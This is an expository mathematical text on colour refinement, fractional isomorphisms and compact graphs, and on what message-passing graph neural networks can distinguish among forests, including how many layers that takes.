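Let $A$ and $B$ be the adjacency matrices of the graphs $G$ and $H$. Each matrix has a row and a column for every vertex of its graph, with a 1 where two vertices are neighbours and a 0 elsewhere. We can write a one-to-one matching between the vertices of $G$ and $H$ as a matrix $X$, where $X_{vw}$ is 1 if $v$ is matched with $w$ and 0 otherwise. The entry of $AX$ at $(v,w)$ is 1 if the partner of $w$ is a neighbour of $v$, and 0 otherwise. The entry of $XB$ at $(v,w)$ is 1 if the partner of $v$ is a neighbour of $w$, and 0 otherwise. The matching is therefore an isomorphism exactly when $AX = XB$.

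Finding such a matrix of zeros and ones is the graph isomorphism problem. According to *Combinatorial optimization with bounded subdeterminants* (2026), nobody knows a polynomial-time algorithm for it, meaning one whose number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of $n$. The problem becomes much easier if we allow fractions. We keep $AX = XB$ but require only that $X$ is doubly stochastic, meaning that its entries are not negative and every row and column adds up to 1. These conditions form a linear program, which we can solve in polynomial time. A solution is a fractional isomorphism, in which $X_{vw}$ is the share of $v$ that goes to $w$. Gottfried Tinhofer, and later Ramana, Scheinerman and Ullman, proved that a fractional isomorphism exists exactly when colour refinement does not distinguish the graphs.

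If the graphs have the same final colours, we can spread each vertex evenly over the vertices of its colour in the other graph. That is, $X_{vw} = 1/s$ if $v$ and $w$ share a colour that $s$ vertices have in each graph, and $X_{vw}=0$ otherwise. Now let $v$ belong to a colour class of size $s$ and $w$ to one of size $s'$. If each vertex of the first class has $p$ neighbours in the second, and each vertex of the second has $q$ in the first, then the $(v,w)$ entry is $p/s'$ in $AX$ and $q/s$ in $XB$. These are equal because $sp$ and $s'q$ both count the neighbouring pairs between the two classes.

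Conversely, let $X$ be a fractional isomorphism. We show round by round that $X_{vw}>0$ only if $v$ and $w$ have the same colour. This is trivial in round 0 if the graphs have no labels. Suppose it holds in some round, and take a colour $c$ of that round. Let $d_v$ be the number of neighbours of colour $c$ that $v$ has in $G$, and let $e_w$ be the same number for $w$ in $H$. Adding up the equations in $AX=XB$ over all $w$ of colour $c$, and then over all $v$ of colour $c$, gives

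$$d_v=\sum_w X_{vw}\,e_w,\qquad e_w=\sum_v X_{vw}\,d_v.$$

Each $d_v$ is thus a weighted average of the numbers $e_w$, and each $e_w$ is a weighted average of the numbers $d_v$. Averaging with a doubly stochastic matrix lowers the sum of the squares unless every average is over equal numbers. Since averaging takes $e$ to $d$ and $d$ back to $e$, both have the same sum of squares, so $d_v=e_w$ whenever $X_{vw}>0$. This holds for every colour $c$, so $v$ and $w$ also get the same colour in the next round. Because the rows and columns of $X$ add up to 1, both graphs have the same number of vertices of each colour.

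For the six-vertex cycle and two triangles, we could set all 36 entries to $1/6$. *Nonlocal Games Through Communication Complexity and Quantum Cryptography* (2025) gives a solution with fewer nonzero entries. Number the cycle's vertices from 0 to 5 in order, and call the triangles' vertices 0, 1, 2 and 0′, 1′, 2′. Then

$$X=\tfrac12\begin{pmatrix} I & I\\ I & I\end{pmatrix},$$

where $I$ is the $3\times 3$ matrix with ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere. Vertices 0 and 3 of the cycle each go half to 0 and half to 0′, and the other vertices follow the same pattern. Vertex 0 has the neighbours 1 and 5 in the cycle, whose halves go to 1, 1′, 2 and 2′. These four are also the neighbours of 0 and 0′ in the triangles, so the equation balances. No solution consists of whole numbers, because the graphs are not isomorphic.

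If one of the graphs is a forest, this cannot happen. The linear program then has a solution only if the graphs are isomorphic.

### Compact graphs

Even when two graphs are isomorphic, solving the linear program can give a matrix of fractions. To see when we can avoid this, we compare a graph with itself. An automorphism is an isomorphism from a graph to itself, and a fractional automorphism is a doubly stochastic matrix $X$ with $AX = XA$. The fractional automorphisms form a polytope, a bounded region with flat sides, whose corners are the points that are not averages of other points in it. Every automorphism is a corner, but there may be other corners. Tinhofer (1991), in *A note on compact graphs*, calls a graph compact if the automorphisms are the only corners. Every fractional automorphism of a compact graph is a weighted average of automorphisms.

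The path $P_5$ with vertices $a,b,c,d,e$ is compact. A fractional automorphism $X$ matches only vertices of the same colour, so it fixes $c$ and divides $a$ between $a$ and $e$, and $b$ between $b$ and $d$. The entry at $(a,b)$ is $X_{bb}$ in $AX$ and $X_{aa}$ in $XA$. Since $AX = XA$, these entries have the same value $s$, and $X$ is $s$ times the identity plus $1-s$ times the permutation matrix that reverses the path. The polytope of fractional automorphisms is therefore a line segment whose ends are the path's two automorphisms.

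Arvind and colleagues prove that every graph that colour refinement identifies is compact, so every forest is compact. If a graph $H$ is isomorphic to a compact graph $G$, then every corner of the polytope of fractional isomorphisms from $G$ to $H$ is an isomorphism. A program that computes a corner therefore finds an isomorphism.

This method also works for some graphs that colour refinement does not identify. For example, all cycles are compact. The linear program for the six-vertex cycle and two triangles has solutions, but every corner of the solution set contains fractions, which proves that the graphs are not isomorphic.

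*Computing fixed point free automorphisms of graphs* (2026) adds the condition that the diagonal of $X$ is zero to the program, which then tests in polynomial time whether a compact graph has an automorphism that moves every vertex. Any solution is an average of automorphisms, each of which must also have a zero diagonal, so it moves every vertex. Reversing the four-vertex path moves every vertex, but every automorphism of the five-vertex path $P_5$ fixes the middle one. The paper leaves open whether we can also test in polynomial time for an automorphism that moves every vertex and is its own inverse.

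The Petersen graph is not compact. Its ten vertices are the pairs of objects from a set of five, and two vertices are neighbours if their pairs have no object in common. Each vertex has three neighbours, so $A/3$ is a fractional automorphism that spreads every vertex over its neighbours. Baptista, Coutinho and colleagues (2026), in *Compact graphs and quantum automorphisms*, use this matrix as an example of a fractional automorphism that is not an average of automorphisms. If it were, some automorphism would send every vertex to a neighbour. But every automorphism of this graph comes from rearranging the five objects. If a rearrangement sends object $i$ to a different object $j$, it sends the pair $\{i,j\}$ to a pair that also contains $j$, so the two pairs are not neighbours.

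In 2015, Arvind and colleagues left open whether a polynomial-time algorithm can recognise compact graphs. They proved that the problem is P-hard, which means that every problem with a polynomial-time algorithm reduces to it by a very simple translation. This makes a fast parallel algorithm unlikely, but a polynomial-time one may still exist. There is a partial test for circulant graphs, whose vertices can be arranged in a circle so that turning it by one place is an automorphism. Schreck and Tinhofer found a condition that guarantees that a circulant graph is compact, and *Canonization of a random circulant graph by counting walks* (2023) points out that this condition can be checked in polynomial time.

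The general question still appears to be open in late 2026. Bhattacharjee, Panse and Sarma (2026), in *A Hierarchy of Tinhofer Graphs*, know of no polynomial-time test for several related classes. Baptista and colleagues observe that almost all graphs are compact but give no way to check a particular graph. The *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026), a list of AI-generated results from October, has an entry on the complexity of Weisfeiler-Leman refinement but none whose title mentions compact graphs. The question does not matter for forests, since we can easily check that a graph has no cycles.

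### Counting maps from trees

A homomorphism from a graph $F$ to a graph $G$ sends each vertex of $F$ to a vertex of $G$ so that neighbours go to neighbours. Two vertices of $F$ may go to the same vertex of $G$. We write $\hom(F,G)$ for the number of homomorphisms from $F$ to $G$. László Lovász proved that these numbers, taken over all graphs $F$, determine $G$ up to isomorphism. Zdeněk Dvořák in 2010, and Dell and colleagues in 2018, proved that colour refinement fails to distinguish two graphs $G$ and $H$ exactly when $\hom(F,G) = \hom(F,H)$ for every tree $F$. The counts from trees therefore determine a forest up to isomorphism, even when we compare it with graphs that have cycles.

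We can work out the counts for small trees by hand. To map the three-vertex path $P_3$ into $G$, we choose a vertex of $G$ for the middle and then, independently, a neighbour of that vertex for each end, so the count is the sum of the squared degrees. For the four-vertex path $P_4$, we choose an edge of $G$ for the middle edge, in either direction, and then a neighbour of each of its endpoints for the ends of the path. The table compares the two six-vertex spiders.

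| Tree $F$ | $\hom(F,G)$ | Spider 1,2,2 | Spider 1,1,3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single vertex | $n$ | 6 | 6 |
| Single edge | $2m$ | 10 | 10 |
| $P_3$ | $\sum_v \deg(v)^2$ | 20 | 20 |
| Star with three leaves | $\sum_v \deg(v)^3$ | 46 | 46 |
| $P_4$ | $2\sum_{uv}\deg(u)\deg(v)$ | 38 | 36 |

In the last row, the sum runs over all edges $uv$. The first four counts depend only on the degrees, which are the same in both spiders, while the last also depends on which degrees are next to each other. The $P_4$ count also separates $P_5$ from the triangle with a separate edge, since it is 24 for the first and 26 for the second, even though $P_4$ has no cycle. But no tree separates the six-vertex cycle from two triangles. If the tree has $k$ vertices, we can map its first vertex to any of six vertices and each later one to either of two neighbours, so both counts are $6\cdot 2^{k-1}$.

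Tree counts match colours because the colour of a vertex $v$ determines, for every rooted tree, the number of maps that send the root to $v$. We can build every rooted tree from single vertices with two steps. Joining two trees at their roots multiplies their counts at $v$, and adding a new root above the old one replaces the count at $v$ with the sum of the counts at the neighbours of $v$.

We can also recover the colours from the counts. In the spiders every degree $d$ is 1, 2 or 3, so $(d-2)(d-3)/2$ is 1 for a leaf and 0 for any other vertex. Expanding this expression and adding it up over all vertices gives

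$$\text{number of leaves}=\tfrac12\hom(P_3,G)-\tfrac52\hom(P_2,G)+3\hom(P_1,G)=10-25+18=3.$$

If we add a new root above each tree in this combination, we get the number of leaves next to a given vertex. We can again get products of such numbers by joining trees at their roots, so we can pick out the colours of round 2, and then those of later rounds, in the same way. Two graphs with equal tree counts therefore have equal numbers of vertices of every colour. Dell and colleagues prove this by solving a system of linear equations, and find that trees of height at most $n-1$ are enough for a graph with $n$ vertices.

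Colour refinement can check whether two graphs agree on all these counts. Dell and colleagues remark that this is faster than any known method for computing even one of the counts when the tree is part of the input.

The theorem fails if we use only counts from paths instead of counts from all trees. Dell and colleagues give two graphs that colour refinement distinguishes even though they have equal counts from every path. They also show that two graphs have equal counts from all paths exactly when $AX=XB$ has a solution in which each row and column sums to 1 but entries may be negative.

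### Interchangeable vertices

In a forest, two vertices have the same final colour exactly when an automorphism maps one to the other. The cell-by-cell matching of forests already implies that vertices of the same colour are interchangeable, but compactness gives a shorter proof. The matrix that spreads each vertex evenly over its cell is a fractional automorphism, so by compactness it is a weighted average of automorphisms of the forest. If $v$ and $w$ share a cell, the matrix entry at $(v,w)$ is positive, so at least one of these automorphisms maps $v$ to $w$.

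The orbit of a vertex $v$ is the set of vertices to which automorphisms can map $v$, so the cells of a forest are its orbits. Therefore, if two vertices of a forest are in different orbits, some C² formula is true of one and false of the other, and some rooted tree has different counts at the two.

*Perfect Combinatorial Structures in Coding Theory and Cryptography* (2026) contains a stronger result for compact graphs. It covers every partition in which all vertices of a group have equally many neighbours in any given group, not only the stable partition. Each such partition consists of the orbits of some collection of automorphisms. In two separate copies of $P_3$, for example, we can put each middle vertex in its own group and the two ends of each path in a group together. These four groups are the orbits of the automorphisms that can reverse either path but do not swap the two paths.

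Some graphs that are not compact also have cells equal to their orbits. In the Petersen graph, for example, all ten vertices share one cell, and for any two vertices, some automorphism maps one to the other.

Because cells are orbits, we can use colour refinement to construct an isomorphism between two isomorphic forests. We pick a vertex in one forest and any vertex of the same colour in the other, give both the same new label, and run colour refinement again. We repeat this until no two vertices in the same forest share a colour, and then match vertices of equal colour across the two forests. Any choice works, because some isomorphism maps the first chosen vertex to the second, so the labelled forests are still isomorphic. Tinhofer proved that this procedure works for all compact graphs.

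The procedure can fail for other graphs. In two copies of $C_3+C_4$, all vertices start with the same colour, so we might label a triangle vertex in one copy and a square vertex in the other. Colour refinement then distinguishes the labelled copies, and the procedure wrongly reports that the original graphs are not isomorphic.

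## When does a message-passing network inherit the result?

A message-passing network can separate all forests with at most $n$ vertices if its layers give different vectors to vertices of different colours and its readout gives different outputs for different multisets of vectors. Sum aggregation makes this possible, but mean and maximum aggregation fail even on very small trees. No choice of functions lets a network separate graphs that colour refinement cannot.

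### Equal colours give equal vectors

Suppose a vertex's starting vector depends only on its label. If two vertices $v$ and $w$, in the same graph or different graphs, have the same colour after $t$ rounds, they have the same vector after $t$ layers. *How Powerful are Graph Neural Networks?* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2018) and *Weisfeiler and Leman Go Neural* (Morris, Ritzert and colleagues, 2018) both prove this by induction.

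In round 0, equal colours mean equal labels and therefore equal vectors. Now assume the claim for round $t$, and let $v$ and $w$ have the same colour after $t+1$ rounds. Then after $t$ rounds they had the same colour, and their neighbours had the same multiset of colours. We can therefore pair the neighbours of $v$ with those of $w$ so that partners had the same colour. By assumption, partners had the same vector after round $t$, and so did $v$ and $w$. So $f_{\text{agg}}$ and $f_{\text{up}}$ get the same inputs at both vertices and return the same new vector.

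If two graphs have the same multiset of colours after $T$ rounds, they also have the same multiset of vectors after $T$ layers, and any readout gives both the same output. The proof holds whatever functions the network uses, so wider vectors or better training cannot remove the limit. It requires starting vectors that depend only on labels. The limit does not apply to a network that gives each vertex its own serial number, but that network's output may depend on the order in which a computer stores the vertices.

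### Adding up codes for the neighbours

For the converse, we need injective functions, which always give different outputs for different inputs. Let $f_{\text{agg}}$ and $f_{\text{up}}$ be injective, and suppose that vertices with different colours after $t$ rounds always have different vectors. If two vertices have different colours after $t+1$ rounds, then their own colours or their neighbours' colours differed after $t$ rounds. The corresponding vectors differed too, so by injectivity the two vertices' new vectors also differ. With an injective readout and enough layers, the network therefore distinguishes any two graphs that colour refinement distinguishes.

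Different multisets of vectors can have the same sum, which is why Morgan's method loses information. Xu and colleagues avoid this problem by replacing each vector with a code before adding. Suppose that every vertex has fewer than $N$ neighbours, and number the vectors that can occur $1, 2, 3, \dots$. The vector with number $k$ gets the code $N^{-k}$. When the sum of the neighbours' codes is written in base $N$, its $k$-th digit after the point is the number of neighbours with vector $k$. Each of these counts is less than $N$, so nothing carries over, and the sum determines the multiset.

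In the two six-vertex spiders, vertices of degree 1, 2 and 3 have different colours after one round, which we can code with $N=10$ as 0.1, 0.01 and 0.001. The centre of the spider with legs 1, 2 and 2 has neighbours of degrees 1, 2 and 2, whose codes add up to 0.12. In the other spider, the centre's neighbours have degrees 1, 1 and 2, and their codes add up to 0.21.

The layer must also keep the vertex's own vector apart from those of its neighbours. If we simply added its code to the sum, both ends of an edge between a red and a blue vertex would get the code for red plus the code for blue. The layer would then merge two vertices that had different colours at the start. With $f$ for the code, Xu and colleagues use

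$$(1+\epsilon)\,f(h_v)+\sum_{w\in N(v)} f(h_w),$$

where $\epsilon$ is an irrational number such as $\sqrt 2$. Suppose that two vertices get the same total. If their own codes are equal, these cancel, so the sums over the neighbours agree and the multisets are the same. If their own codes are different numbers $p$ and $q$, then $\epsilon(p-q)$ equals a difference between sums of codes. All codes are fractions, so that difference is rational, but $\epsilon(p-q)$ is irrational. This case is therefore impossible.

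In practice a small neural network learns the codes. The resulting architecture, the Graph Isomorphism Network or GIN, has layers of the form

$$h_v^{(t)}=\text{MLP}\Big((1+\epsilon)\,h_v^{(t-1)}+\sum_{w\in N(v)}h_w^{(t-1)}\Big).$$

MLP stands for multi-layer perceptron, a network that alternates matrix multiplications with a simple nonlinear function. *A Survey on The Expressive Power of Graph Neural Networks* (2020) calls the result strong because one fixed set of parameters serves a whole class of graphs. The survey also notes that the proof needs a countable set of possible labels. This holds for chemical elements but not for arbitrary real numbers.

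The perceptron must have more than one layer. If the network applies only a matrix and the function $\max(x,0)$ to each neighbour before adding, it cannot distinguish five neighbours with the value 1 from two neighbours with the values 2 and 3. All these values are positive, so in each coordinate the function either leaves every term unchanged or sets every term to zero. Both sums are therefore 5 times the matrix entry for that coordinate, or both are zero.

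### Weights for simple layers

Morris and colleagues show that simple layers can match colour refinement on a given graph if the layers can add constants and different labels start with linearly independent vectors (none is a weighted sum of the others). They use the common layer $\sigma(W_1h_v+W_2\sum_w h_w+b)$, where $b$ is a vector of constants. On an unlabelled graph they can set $W_1=0$, because recolouring each vertex by its neighbours' colours alone produces the same groups as colour refinement.

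Each layer keeps the vectors of different colours linearly independent, in three steps:

1. A matrix turns the vector of each colour into a vector with a 1 in that colour's position and zeros elsewhere. Adding these up over the neighbours counts the neighbours of each colour.
2. A second matrix reads the counts as digits in base $n$, which gives each new colour its own number.
3. The layer compares this number with one threshold for each new colour. It outputs $+1$ for every threshold that the number exceeds and $-1$ for the others.

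On the five-vertex path $a,b,c,d,e$, the first layer separates the ends from the inner vertices. In the second layer, we add the number of a vertex's inner neighbours to five times the number of its end neighbours. This gives 1 for $a$ and $e$, 6 for $b$ and $d$, and 2 for $c$. With the thresholds 7, 4 and 1.5, the new vectors are $(-1,-1,-1)$, $(-1,1,1)$ and $(-1,-1,1)$, respectively. They are linearly independent, so the next layer can start again from step 1.

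The nonlinear function in step 3 jumps from $-1$ to $+1$. With $\max(x,0)$ instead, Morris and colleagues need two layers for each round. *Let's Agree to Degree* (Geerts, Mazowiecki and Pérez, 2020) reduces this to one layer.

These weights depend on the graph, whereas a single GIN works for all graphs below a given degree. To get weights that work for all the graphs we care about, we can apply the construction to their disjoint union. Colours in one graph do not depend on the other graphs, so the same weights work for each graph separately. The vectors need more coordinates, because the union has more colours.

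### One network for all forests up to a given size

Up to isomorphism, there are only finitely many unlabelled forests with at most $n$ vertices. Colour refinement separates them all within $n$ rounds, so only finitely many colours occur. A perceptron can take any prescribed values at finitely many points, so it can compute the codes for these colours exactly. We code the final vectors in the same way, with $N>n$, and add the codes over all vertices to get an injective readout. One network therefore assigns a different number $s(F)$ to each of these forests. The same holds for labelled forests if the labels come from a finite set.

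The network must grow with $n$, since a fixed number of layers covers only a fixed distance around each vertex. Luo and Virtema (2026), in *Unifying approach to uniform expressivity of graph neural networks*, call the correspondence with 1-WL non-uniform for a related reason. The correspondence describes which vertices or graphs some network of a given type can separate. Describing what a single network computes on graphs of every size involves weaker logics than C².

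Once a network separates the forests, a few more layers let it approximate any invariant of them. *On the equivalence between graph isomorphism testing and function approximation with GNNs* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2019) proves that, if we can add a few ordinary layers at the end, a class of networks can approximate every invariant function if and only if it can separate every two non-isomorphic graphs. Approximation implies separation because the function that is 1 on graphs isomorphic to $G$ and 0 on all others is an invariant, and a network that approximates it to within 0.1 separates $G$ from every graph not isomorphic to it.

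For the other direction, Chen and colleagues use the tent function

$$\psi(x)=\max(x+1,0)-2\max(x,0)+\max(x-1,0),$$

which is 1 at $x=0$ and 0 wherever $|x|\geq 1$. Let $F_1,F_2,\dots$ be the forests with at most $n$ vertices, one from each isomorphism class, and let $\delta$ be the smallest gap between two of the numbers $s(F_i)$. For any invariant $g$,

$$g(F)=\sum_i g(F_i)\,\psi\!\left(\frac{s(F)-s(F_i)}{\delta}\right).$$

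If $F$ is isomorphic to $F_j$, only the term with $i=j$ is nonzero, and it equals $g(F_j)$. Since $\psi$ consists of three terms of the form $\max(x,0)$, a network can compute the right-hand side exactly. Chen and colleagues state their theorem for all graphs with $n$ vertices, a class on which message-passing networks do not meet the condition. The argument for finitely many labels uses only that there are finitely many graphs, so it also works for forests. If labels vary continuously, the networks approximate continuous invariants instead of computing them exactly.

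Message-passing networks can thus compute the diameter of a tree (the greatest distance between two vertices), its number of automorphisms and the size of its largest set of non-adjacent vertices. Jegelka lists the diameter among the properties that these networks cannot decide on general graphs. The formula shows only that suitable weights exist, and training may not find them. The formula is also impractical to use because it has one term for every forest.

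### Mean and maximum aggregation

Suppose all vertices start with the same vector and the network takes the mean or the maximum over the neighbours. In a tree with at least two vertices, every vertex has a neighbour, and the mean or maximum of copies of a single vector is that vector. In each layer, $f_{\text{up}}$ therefore receives the same two inputs at every vertex of every such tree, so all the vertices get the same new vector. With a mean or maximum readout, the network gives all these trees the same output. A sum readout can recover only the number of vertices.

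The aggregations also differ when the neighbours have different vectors. Let a red neighbour have the vector $(1,0)$ and a green one $(0,1)$.

| Neighbours | Sum | Mean | Maximum |
|---|---|---|---|
| red, green | (1, 1) | (1/2, 1/2) | (1, 1) |
| red, green, green | (1, 2) | (1/3, 2/3) | (1, 1) |
| red, red, green, green | (2, 2) | (1/2, 1/2) | (1, 1) |

Xu and colleagues prove in general that, with suitable codes, the mean determines the proportion of each vector among the neighbours, while the maximum determines only which vectors occur.

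If every vertex starts with its degree, a mean network can recover everything a sum network computes. Multiplying the proportions by the number of neighbours gives the exact counts, so the network only has to carry the degree from layer to layer. The theorem for forests then holds again, given an injective readout.

A network that aggregates by maximum can fail to distinguish two trees even when each vertex starts with its degree as a feature. Suppose two trees each have two hubs joined by an edge, with four more branches attached to each hub. Every branch is either a single leaf or a path with two vertices, attached at one end. In the first tree, each hub has two branches of each kind. In the second, one hub has three leaves and one path, and the other has one leaf and three paths. Both trees have 14 vertices and the same degrees, and every hub has neighbours of degrees 1, 2 and 5. Corresponding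 vertices on the branches also have neighbours of the same degrees in both trees. The trees differ only in how many neighbours of each kind the hubs have. The maximum ignores these numbers, so the network gives both trees the same multiset of vectors in every layer.

Xu and colleagues saw the mean fail on Reddit discussion threads, where vertices are users and edges join users who replied to each other. When all vertices started with the same vector, mean networks classified threads with 50.0% accuracy for two classes and 20.0% for five, the same as guessing. Sum networks reached 92.4% and 57.5%. With degrees as starting vectors, mean networks with MLPs could in principle have matched the sum networks, but they improved only to 71.2% and 41.3%.

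### Mean and maximum readouts

Whatever the aggregation, a mean readout cannot distinguish a tree from two copies of it, because the second copy doubles the number of times each vector occurs and leaves the mean unchanged. More generally, a mean readout can determine only the proportions in which different trees occur as components of a forest, and a maximum readout can determine only which trees occur.

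If every input is a single tree, the final colour of any one vertex determines the whole tree, so two non-isomorphic trees have no final colour in common. A network with sum aggregation, enough layers and suitable codes for the colours can therefore separate them with either a mean or a maximum readout. For forests, a mean readout can do the same if it also receives the number of vertices, because multiplying the mean by that number gives the sum.

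### Dividing by the degrees

The graph convolutional network of Kipf and Welling, or GCN, is a popular architecture that scales each neighbour's vector by the degrees of both vertices. With $d_v$ for the degree of $v$, its layers are

$$h_v^{(t)}=\sigma\left(W\left(\frac{h_v^{(t-1)}}{1+d_v}+\sum_{w\in N(v)}\frac{h_w^{(t-1)}}{\sqrt{(1+d_v)(1+d_w)}}\right)\right).$$

On trees, the square roots can make this differ from a mean over the vertex and its neighbours, although Xu and colleagues treat it as one. If all vertices of the three-vertex path start with the value 1, the expression in the large brackets is about 0.91 at the ends and 1.15 in the middle, whereas a true mean would be 1 everywhere.

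Geerts and colleagues prove that networks which use degrees in this way separate no more than colour refinement does, but may do so one round earlier. The first layer uses the degrees of $v$ and its neighbours, which colour refinement compares only in round 2. For example, this layer gives about 1.18 and 1.25 for the centres of the two spiders.

They also prove that the plain GCN cannot imitate colour refinement step by step. In a tree with just two vertices, one red and one blue, both vertices have degree 1, so both get half the red vector plus half the blue one, and no choice of $W$ can separate them again. Adding a learnable parameter that weights a vertex's own vector differently from those of its neighbours fixes this. Kipf and Welling had already suggested such a parameter on the basis of experiments, and it does the same job as $\epsilon$ in a GIN.

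*Graph Neural Networks with Local Graph Parameters* (Barceló, Geerts and colleagues, 2021) generalises degree features by adding to the starting vector of each vertex $v$ the number of homomorphisms from a small pattern that send a chosen vertex of the pattern to $v$. If the pattern is a single edge, this number is the degree of $v$. Networks that start with these counts separate no more than colour refinement does when it starts with the same counts as labels. If the pattern is a tree, colour refinement determines the counts after a few rounds without being given them. Degree features can therefore compensate for a weak aggregation or save a round, but they do not let a network distinguish more than colour refinement can.

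### Vertices, edges and other pairs

Many tasks concern single vertices instead of whole graphs. After enough layers with injective functions, a vertex's vector determines its component with that vertex marked, up to isomorphism. On trees of bounded size, a network can therefore compute any property of a vertex that isomorphisms preserve, such as its distance to the farthest leaf. In a forest, a property may also depend on the other components. For example, checking whether a vertex lies in the largest component requires comparing it with the others. The last step then needs the readout as well as the vertex's vector. Together they determine the forest and the vertex's position in it, because vertices with the same final colour are interchangeable.

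Even on a tree, the vectors of two vertices may not determine whether an edge joins them. This matters for link prediction, which is the task of deciding whether two vertices should have an edge between them. A common method computes a score from their two vectors. On the path $a,b,c,d$, reversing the path swaps $b$ and $c$, so these two vertices have the same vector in every message-passing network. A score computed from the vectors of $a$ and $b$ therefore equals the score for $a$ and $c$, although $ab$ is an edge and $ac$ is not. Adding the readout as a third input does not help, because it is the same for both pairs.

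The problem also affects pairs of vertices that are not yet joined by an edge. On the six-vertex path $a,b,c,d,e,f$, the vertices $c$ and $d$ have the same vector, so the possible new edges $ac$ and $ad$ get the same score, although $ac$ would create a triangle and $ad$ a four-vertex cycle. The automorphism that maps $c$ to $d$ also moves $a$ to $f$, so the pairs $ac$ and $ad$ are not interchangeable even though $c$ and $d$ are.

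On trees, the ambiguity disappears if we know that both pairs are edges. Cutting an edge $vw$ leaves two branches. The subtraction argument of Krebs and Verbitsky recovers both branches from the final colours of $v$ and $w$, and joining them by an edge gives back the tree with $vw$ marked. A network can therefore classify the bonds of an acyclic molecule using the vectors of their endpoints, even though these vectors do not determine which atoms share a bond.

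A network can also pass messages between edges instead of vertices. Yang (2026), in *On the Expressive Power of Implicit Line-Graph Higher-Order Weisfeiler-Leman*, analyses colour refinement on edges, where two edges are neighbours if they share an endpoint. This version cannot separate any two graphs that the vertex version fails to separate. If we group the edges by the final colours of their endpoints, edges in the same group have equally many neighbours in every group, so recolouring never splits a group. The theorem for trees also fails for the edge version. In a star with three leaves, each of the three edges touches the other two, as in a triangle, so the edge version cannot distinguish this tree from the triangle. It also assigns no colour to a pair such as $ac$ that is not an edge.

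Marking one of the two vertices solves the problem on trees. If we give $a$ its own label and run a suitable network again on the path $a,b,c,d$, then $b$ is next to the marked vertex and $c$ is not, so their vectors differ. The theorem for labelled trees implies that, in any tree, the second vertex's vector now determines the tree with both vertices marked. We need a separate run of the network for each vertex that we mark.

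## How many layers does a tree need?

A network with $L$ layers can separate two graphs only if colour refinement does so within $L$ rounds. In a forest, the eccentricity of a vertex is its distance to the farthest vertex in its component. The radius of a tree is the smallest eccentricity of its vertices, and the one or two vertices with this eccentricity are its centres. If the largest radius among the components of a forest is $R$, then $R+1$ rounds are enough to identify it, and some forests need all $R+1$.

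### Unrolling from the centre

Let $T$ be a component with radius $r$, and let $c$ be one of its centres. The universal cover from $c$ is $T$ itself, so it ends at depth $r$. After $r+1$ rounds, the colour of $c$ determines the cover down to depth $r+1$, where the cover has no vertices. Any vertex with this colour, in any graph, therefore has the same finite tree as its cover, so its component is isomorphic to $T$ and the vertex is a centre of that component.

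Let $F$ be a forest with $n$ vertices and largest radius $R$, and let $H$ be a graph with the same multiset of colours after $R+1$ rounds. The earlier counting argument, applied only to the centres, shows that $H$ has as many copies of each component of $F$ as $F$ does. These copies contain $n$ vertices in total, and $H$ has only $n$ vertices, so $H$ has no other components and is isomorphic to $F$.

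A tree with $n$ vertices has radius at most $\lfloor n/2\rfloor$ (half of $n$, rounded down), and the path reaches this maximum. A network with $\lfloor n/2\rfloor+1$ layers can therefore separate all forests with at most $n$ vertices, provided that its layers and readout lose no information. Trees with a small radius need far fewer layers, such as a star, which has radius 1 however many leaves it has.

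A single tree with at least two vertices needs only $r$ rounds. Suppose that $H$ has the same colours as $T$ after $r$ rounds. The degrees agree, so $H$ has $n-1$ edges. The colours also determine which vertices are the middle of a walk of length $2r$ that never immediately retraces an edge. $T$ has at most one such vertex, because the middle of a path of length $2r$ is the only centre. A graph with a cycle has at least three, because every vertex of the cycle is one. So $H$ has no cycle and, since it has $n-1$ edges, is a tree. Some vertex of $H$ has the colour of $c$, and the $n$ vertices within $r$ steps of it form a copy of $T$. These are all the vertices of $H$, so $H$ is a copy of $T$.

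### Radius or diameter?

A common rule of thumb is to use as many layers as the diameter. A tree of radius $r$ has diameter $2r$ or $2r-1$, so this is about twice as many layers as needed to tell whole trees apart.

Outputs for single vertices can need the larger number of layers. Pikhurko and Verbitsky prove that the colours of two vertices in non-isomorphic trees differ no later than one round after the smaller of their eccentricities. An end of the path $P_n$ and an end of $P_{n+1}$ first differ in round $n$, which is the latest round this bound allows.

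A network may need more layers to separate two vertices of a tree than to identify the tree. Suppose a vertex $c$ has two neighbours, $a$ and $b$. Two legs with 10 vertices each are attached to $a$, and a leg with 10 vertices and another with 11 are attached to $b$. This tree has radius 12, so 12 rounds identify it. But the end of a 10-vertex leg at $a$ and the end of the 10-vertex leg at $b$ first get different colours in round 21, because the nearest difference between their surroundings is 20 steps away. At that distance, the other leg at $a$ ends, while the other leg at $b$ continues for one more vertex.

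### Two forests that need one more round

For every $L\geq 1$, $L$ rounds do not distinguish $P_{2L}+P_{2L+2}$ from $P_{2L+1}+P_{2L+1}$. After $L$ rounds, the colour of a vertex on a path determines its distance to an end only if that distance is less than $L$. A path with at least $2L$ vertices has no vertex that close to both ends. It therefore has two vertices at each distance $0,1,\dots,L-1$ from the nearer end, and all its other vertices share one colour. Each forest consists of two such paths and has $4L+2$ vertices, of which $4L$ are at distance less than $L$ from an end and two are not, so the multisets of colours agree.

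For $L=2$ the forests are $P_4+P_6$ and $P_5+P_5$. In the table, A is an end, B is a vertex of degree 2 next to an end, and C is a vertex whose neighbours both have degree 2.

| Round | $P_4+P_6$ | $P_5+P_5$ |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | ten vertices of one colour | ten vertices of one colour |
| 1 | degree 1: four; degree 2: six | degree 1: four; degree 2: six |
| 2 | A: four; B: four; C: two | A: four; B: four; C: two |
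| 3 | A:{B} four; B:{A,B} two; B:{A,C} two; C:{B,C} two | A:{B} four; B:{A,C} four; C:{B,B} two |

The two vertices of type C are next to each other in $P_6$, but in $P_5+P_5$ they lie in different components. This difference first affects the colours in round 3. A two-layer network therefore gives both forests the same output, however wide it is, but three layers with suitable sums can separate them. If the vertices start with their degrees as features, the network begins at round 1 and two layers are enough.

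The path $P_{2L+1}$ has radius $L$, so the bound of $R+1$ rounds is exact for two copies of it. A single path attains the bound for trees. By the same counting, colour refinement first separates $P_n$ from $P_{n-3}+C_3$ in round $\lfloor (n-1)/2\rfloor$, which is round $r$ when $n=2r+1$.

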